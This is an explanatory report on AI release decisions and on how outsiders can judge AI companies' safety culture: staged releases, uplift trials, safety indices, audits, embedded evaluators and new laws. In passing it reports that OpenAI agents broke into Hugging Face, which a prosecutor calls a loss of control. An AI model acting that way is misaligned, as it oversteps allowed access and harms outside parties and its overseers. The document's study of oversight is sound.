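In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

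In August 2019, two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, more than two months before OpenAI's final release in November. Anyone who wanted to abuse the model could have used this copy, but little abuse came to light. This suggests that OpenAI's nine-month wait prevented little harm. It is better evidence than how little abuse was reported after November, because the students' copy came out without OpenAI's preparations.

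OpenAI could still defend the wait. It used the time to study how well software and people could detect machine-written text, and it wanted to practise staged release before a more dangerous model required it. It also had to decide in February, before it knew how little would happen. But critics at the time complained that outside researchers could not study the model, and their complaint looks reasonable on the evidence available now. The case is a poor guide to more capable models, because GPT-2 often drifted off topic within a page, which gave spammers little reason to prefer it to paid writers.

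### A laboratory trial with novices

Many companies restrict answers about biology because they fear that a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested part of that fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with leading AI models.

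Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The models had scored well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that such scores can overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work. It also suggests that some precautions companies took in 2025 were stronger than the danger from novices required.

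But nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of nine percentage points in the success rate to a rise of six, and a rise of six points would almost double the rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

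The trial shows even less about newer models. Its participants finished in August 2025, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The result could be different if newer models are better at spotting mistakes in photographs of experiments, or if people have become better at using AI. The trial also didn't examine trained scientists, who might gain more because they can already do the manual work. The results took about six months to appear, and by then companies had released newer models. Trials like this can correct a company's assumptions, but their results will usually be out of date when the company has to decide on a launch.

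### The limits of case evidence

Because we now know that the testers who disliked the April 2025 update were right, their warning looks clearer than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by then. Ignoring the testers was a serious mistake if only the April update had made them uneasy, but the company could have learned little from their unease if they had felt it about all five. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't include how testers felt about the other updates, so we can't tell how much weight the warning deserved.

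Lawsuits are also evidence of harms but not of benefits. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent. Suppose that over a year the chatbot led 300 people to get help that saved their lives and contributed to the deaths of 100 others. The public would hear mainly about the 100 deaths. Those deaths would still be avoidable if a better safeguard could have prevented them while still saving the 300, but they would not show that people would have been safer without the chatbot.

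The fact that someone used a chatbot before dying by suicide also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the death. About 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some would have discussed their plans with it. Transcripts are better evidence than use alone because they show what ChatGPT wrote and how the person responded, but they can't show what the person would have done without it.

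A controlled comparison would help detect common harms but not rare ones. Suppose OpenAI gave an update to a million users for four weeks and kept another million on the old version. At the world average, about seven people in each group would die by suicide in that time. If the update raised the risk by half, the expected number would be about ten, a difference nobody could reliably tell from chance, and OpenAI would not learn of most of the deaths. It could instead measure warning signs, such as how often the model endorses a dangerous plan. OpenAI ran a comparison before the April update, but mainly measured what users liked.

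A delay that prevents harm leaves less evidence than a release that causes it. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in 2026, and nobody can say how many attacks, if any, that prevented. It is just as hard to identify the people who would have benefited from the model in those months. A collection of known cases will therefore include many releases that went wrong and few delays that prevented harm or were unnecessary, so it can't show how often companies release too early. It is more useful for judging individual decisions.

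| Case | Could the company have foreseen the harm? | Was a safeguard or feasible delay available? | Would it probably have prevented the harm? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Yes, from a complaint during the earlier trial | Yes, a limit on conversation length | Yes, mostly | Any lasting harm to users |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Only a hint of emotional dependence | Yes, more time | Unclear, because the hurried tests covered other dangers | Whether a slower review would have followed up the hint |
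| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Partly, from testers' doubts | Yes, the previous version | Yes | How many people it hurt, and how badly |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | Probably | Probably, if the alleged alerts existed | Disputed | A court's findings, and what he would have done otherwise |
| Wan Bowen, 2026 | Probably | Possibly, a newer model | Unclear | How newer models would have answered her questions |
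| Grok image editing, 2025–26 | Yes, from reports months earlier | Yes, within about three weeks | Yes, for many of the images | How many people had not consented |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Feared, but little occurred | Yes, staged release | Little sign that it prevented any | What would have happened with full release in February |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | Feared, but the trial found no significant effect | Yes, filters on biology | No harm to assess | Larger trials, newer models and trained users |

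## Judging a company's safety culture from outside

Outsiders learned about most of these failures only after the harm had happened. An official, a business customer or a researcher weighing a job offer has to judge a company earlier, mostly from evidence the company chose to release.

### Signs, and how easily a company can stage them

| Sign | What an outsider can check | How a careless company could stage it |
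|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Whether they fix conditions in advance, and how they have changed | Write rules too vague to break |
| System cards on time | The dates of the card and the launch | Publish a thin card |
| Releases delayed at a cost | Whether the original date was public, and what the delay cost | Announce a delay to a date nobody had seen |
| Incidents disclosed before the press finds them | Who published first | Disclose small incidents and keep quiet about a large one |
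| Safety staff retained | Names on old system cards, and public job histories | Tie people to the company with shares they can't yet sell |
| Outside testers with time and freedom to publish | The testers' own account of their terms | Choose friendly testers or narrow questions |

A sign of good safety culture is useful only if careful companies show it more often than careless ones. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful, and that 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones publish their system cards on time. If a company publishes its card on time, the chance that it is careful rises from 50% to only about 54%.

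Now suppose that 40% of careful companies, but only 5% of careless ones, have given up a launch that their chief executive wanted. Learning that a company had done this would raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to 89%. Learning that it never had would lower the chance only to 39%, because many careful companies haven't yet needed to. These percentages are invented, but they show why an outsider who gives every sign the same weight will overrate companies that are good at paperwork.

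AI companies also publish less information for outsiders to judge them by than they used to. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. The index measures only how much companies disclose, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

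### Two sets of grades

In December 2025, six researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the passage that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see how they reached it.

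Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower for risk culture. A company that copied its best competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest for governance, where the figures were 75% and 20%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

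The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies from policies, research papers, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies.

| | SaferAI's study | AI Safety Index |
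|---|---|---|
| What it grades | 12 published frameworks | The safety practices of nine companies |
| Who grades | SaferAI's researchers | Seven volunteer experts |
| Criteria | 65 | 37, in six areas |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) |
| Middle | 18% | Z.ai, D- (0.88) |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F (0.33) |

For governance and accountability, the area of the index closest to culture, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. No company scored above a D+ for its preparations against existential risks.

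Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. If the overall score is a plain average, one reviewer marking OpenAI a step higher in every category would have raised the score by about 0.04, enough for a C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to result from such a small change in marking.

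The institute publishes the index to pressure companies through their reputations, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. A company could reasonably complain that the reviewers grade harshly. But harsh grading would lower every company's score, and would not by itself explain why one company ranks above another.

### Why good grades can miss bad conduct

SaferAI's researchers warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. The two invented companies that treated a late test result differently had identical policies, so they would have received identical scores. A framework can also make a company look worse than it is. If lawyers remove a specific promise because the company could now be fined for breaking it, the score falls even if nobody there changes what they do.

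The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring how companies act. It has 34 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing and three about internal deployment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies answered. But the institute sends the survey to the companies, not to engineers who may be afraid to use the reporting channels, so the replies describe how management thinks those channels work.

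Such an assessment can miss important evidence. Axios reported the grades on 7 July. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests than its competitors. Four days later, its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. No public document mentioned the warning sign that a team at OpenAI had noticed in May, so the reviewers could not have considered it.

### What an audit of culture would involve

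To learn about a warning like the one in May, someone from outside has to see internal records and talk to staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, proposes that independent experts do this regularly. They would check a company's claims about safety and security, and would also examine how it makes decisions. The paper lists governance records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews among the things auditors should have access to. If we add the surveys that researchers use to measure safety climate, an audit of culture could go like this:

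1. The auditors read the records of recent launches, including test results, exceptions and staff warnings.
2. They choose whom to interview, and hold the interviews in private.
3. They survey all staff anonymously.
4. They compare managers' answers with engineers' answers, and both with the records.
5. They let the company correct factual errors, then publish their conclusions and a list of what they could not check.

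A problem like Boeing's would show up in the fourth step. Suppose 90% of managers but only 50% of engineers agree that anyone could halt a launch without hurting their career. If there are nine engineers for each manager, the company could truthfully announce that a majority of staff, 54%, feel free to speak up, but the more important finding would be that managers don't know how afraid their engineers are.

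A low response rate can make a survey nearly useless. If 400 of 1,000 engineers reply and 70% of them feel safe raising concerns, the share of all engineers who feel safe could be anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on what the other 600 think. Interviews can narrow that range if the auditors also approach people who didn't reply.

Records are useful because they don't depend on how employees feel or whether they dare to speak up. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs could have quickly determined whether Jan Leike's complaint about computing power was accurate.

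The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and according to the paper, neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit today could therefore detect carelessness more reliably than dishonesty.

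Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. The paper calls for them to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also suggests looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, groups that would gain work from such a system. This is one reason its proposal for a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation matters.

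### How the embedded evaluators have fared

The closest thing to such an audit so far is the work of the embedded evaluators Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei's pledge of "ongoing, employee-like access". Under that pledge, the evaluators would also report incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many of the risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, which people who test only the finished model cannot see.

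Anthropic made an awkward choice when it named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions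 but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published, so the evaluators seem to have won some concessions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

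| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Can the company block a finding? | No, but it can require narrow redactions | It can ask for confidential details to be left out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
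| Can evaluators explain what they could not see? | They can publicly question redactions | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement, so readers of its reports will at least know where the gaps are.

Those gaps are large where culture is concerned. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz points out that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule works tolerably well for a claim about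 a model, which Apollo can test, but badly for a claim that a manager discouraged a warning, because the employee's word may be the only evidence.

Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks were a central part of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI may add them later. It told NPR that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also plans a second project with Transluce in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions. Judging by the published terms, Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping the September promise.

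OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, engineers who believe the researchers' account will be careful about what they tell outside evaluators such as Apollo.

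Gyges doubts that even METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a meaningful check. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. METR's main protection is that Anthropic would be embarrassed to expel evaluators it had publicly invited.

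### What the law requires

European and Californian rules now require AI companies to disclose some of what these evaluators hope to learn. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises these rules for people who work at AI companies.

| Rule | Date | Duties that touch culture | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies expected to comply from August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Let staff challenge risk decisions, keep risk staff independent, do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
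| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Give risk staff an anonymous channel for warnings, do not retaliate against them | $1 million per violation of the publishing and reporting duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a more detailed framework than California requires, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | None |

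The European code comes closest to regulating culture itself. Its measure on "healthy risk culture" requires companies to allow open discussion of risk decisions and to give risk staff incentives to estimate risk correctly. A bonus for launching by a certain date would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Companies must also remind staff of their whistleblower protections every year. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among those that signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the underlying law.

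The code also recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release, and outsiders can check whether a company allowed that much time. By comparison, OpenAI spent one week testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks.

Under California's law, a large developer must pass anonymous warnings from risk staff to its leaders and send monthly updates to the person who gave the warning. Monthly updates are too slow to help if a launch is planned for the next day, but they make a warning harder to ignore indefinitely. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must regularly summarise the catastrophic risks of their internal use of models.

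The special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. A product engineer who discovers a weak filter might not qualify. She would still be protected if she reasonably believed the company had broken the law, for instance by violating its own published framework, but the filter could be dangerous even if the company had broken no rule.

Illinois also has an audit rule. How useful it is for judging culture will depend on whether auditors can question staff in private or can only check that the right documents exist.

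A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. California's law may matter more for the disclosure it requires than for its fines, because a prosecutor can compare a company's conduct with its published framework.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his allegation that OpenAI's internal culture puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these claims. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to demand internal messages and question managers under oath, which is more than any evaluator has obtained from OpenAI.

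The White House accord has no such force behind it, though it may have had some effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned it when they announced their evaluators. More than two weeks before the accord, Amodei and Altman had promised to admit evaluators, so it probably gave the companies another reason to follow through more than it changed their plans.

### Whether rules breed box-ticking

Critics of such laws argue that a company forced to prove it has a good safety culture will concentrate on the evidence and neglect the culture itself. They expect it to appoint a risk officer with no influence, send the annual whistleblower email and file the forms on time. Past accidents support this objection. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case before its fatal crash, and the Texas City refinery had excellent injury figures before its explosion. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework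 as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and staff who treat a baseline as the goal may stop looking for dangers that the law doesn't mention.

A rule's effect on safety culture depends on what it requires. The rules of NASA's reporting scheme for pilots protected those who reported their mistakes, which drew thousands of reports that managers would otherwise never have seen. California's anonymous channel and ban on retaliation similarly make it less risky to pass on bad news. A rule that only requires a company to describe its culture doesn't give anyone a new reason to report problems.

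Regulators can also make superficial compliance harder. They could ask a company for a list of the last ten warnings it received, with the date of each reply, and let an auditor phone the people who gave them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests protecting audit criteria against gaming and having independent researchers check the quality of audits. These measures would make concern for safety harder to fake, though they wouldn't make managers care about it. The IAEA's three-phase scheme also began with compliance.

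### A worked assessment

Suppose a hospital group is deciding whether to rely on models from Larkfield, an invented AI company. An analyst scores eight signs of the company's safety culture, each from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). She scores them once accepting everything Larkfield has told her, then again using only what she can confirm from other sources or check herself.

| Sign | Evidence | All evidence | Without self-reports |
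|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Pass marks were public before testing. Larkfield says its last model met them all | 2 | 1 |
| System cards on time | The last three appeared on launch day | 2 | 2 |
| Release delayed at a cost | Larkfield says it held a model back for six weeks, but had never announced a date | 2 | Unknown |
| Incidents disclosed first | It disclosed two incidents, but a customer revealed a third | 1 | 1 |
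| Safety staff retained | Larkfield reports that 92% stayed last year. Five of the 11 safety staff named on an earlier system card have left | 1 | 0 |
| Outside testing | Testers confirm they had 15 working days and could publish, but only on cyber risks | 1 | 1 |
| Staff survey | In Larkfield's own survey, 88% said they could stop a launch | 2 | Unknown |
| Warnings answered | Larkfield says it answered all 14 within five days | 2 | Unknown |
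| **Total** | | **13 of 16** | **5 of 10** |

With all the evidence, Larkfield scores 81% and looks like a company with a strong safety culture. Without its own reports, it scores 50%, based on only five signs. Depending on how the three unknown signs turned out, its score could be anywhere from 31% (5 of 16 points) to 69% (11 of 16). The analyst should therefore conclude that she doesn't know how good Larkfield's culture is. She has no grounds for calling it bad, because a careful company would also have told her about its survey and its answered warnings.

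The three signs that dropped out are the most informative about how Larkfield treats bad news. Its best remaining score is for publishing system cards on time, which a careless company could also do. The conflicting staff figures can both be true if Larkfield counts hundreds of junior employees as safety staff while its most experienced people leave.

The analyst can now ask Larkfield for two checks by an outside auditor. In the first, the auditor would read the log of 14 warnings and speak privately to the people who gave them. If the auditor confirmed the company's account, the lowest possible total would rise from 5 to 7. The second check would be a survey run by the same auditor, and equally good results would raise the lowest possible total to 9, or 56%. Both checks might take a few weeks and would expose no trade secrets to the hospital group. If Larkfield refused them, the hospital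 group could limit its use of the models to work where a failure would be easy to notice and reverse.
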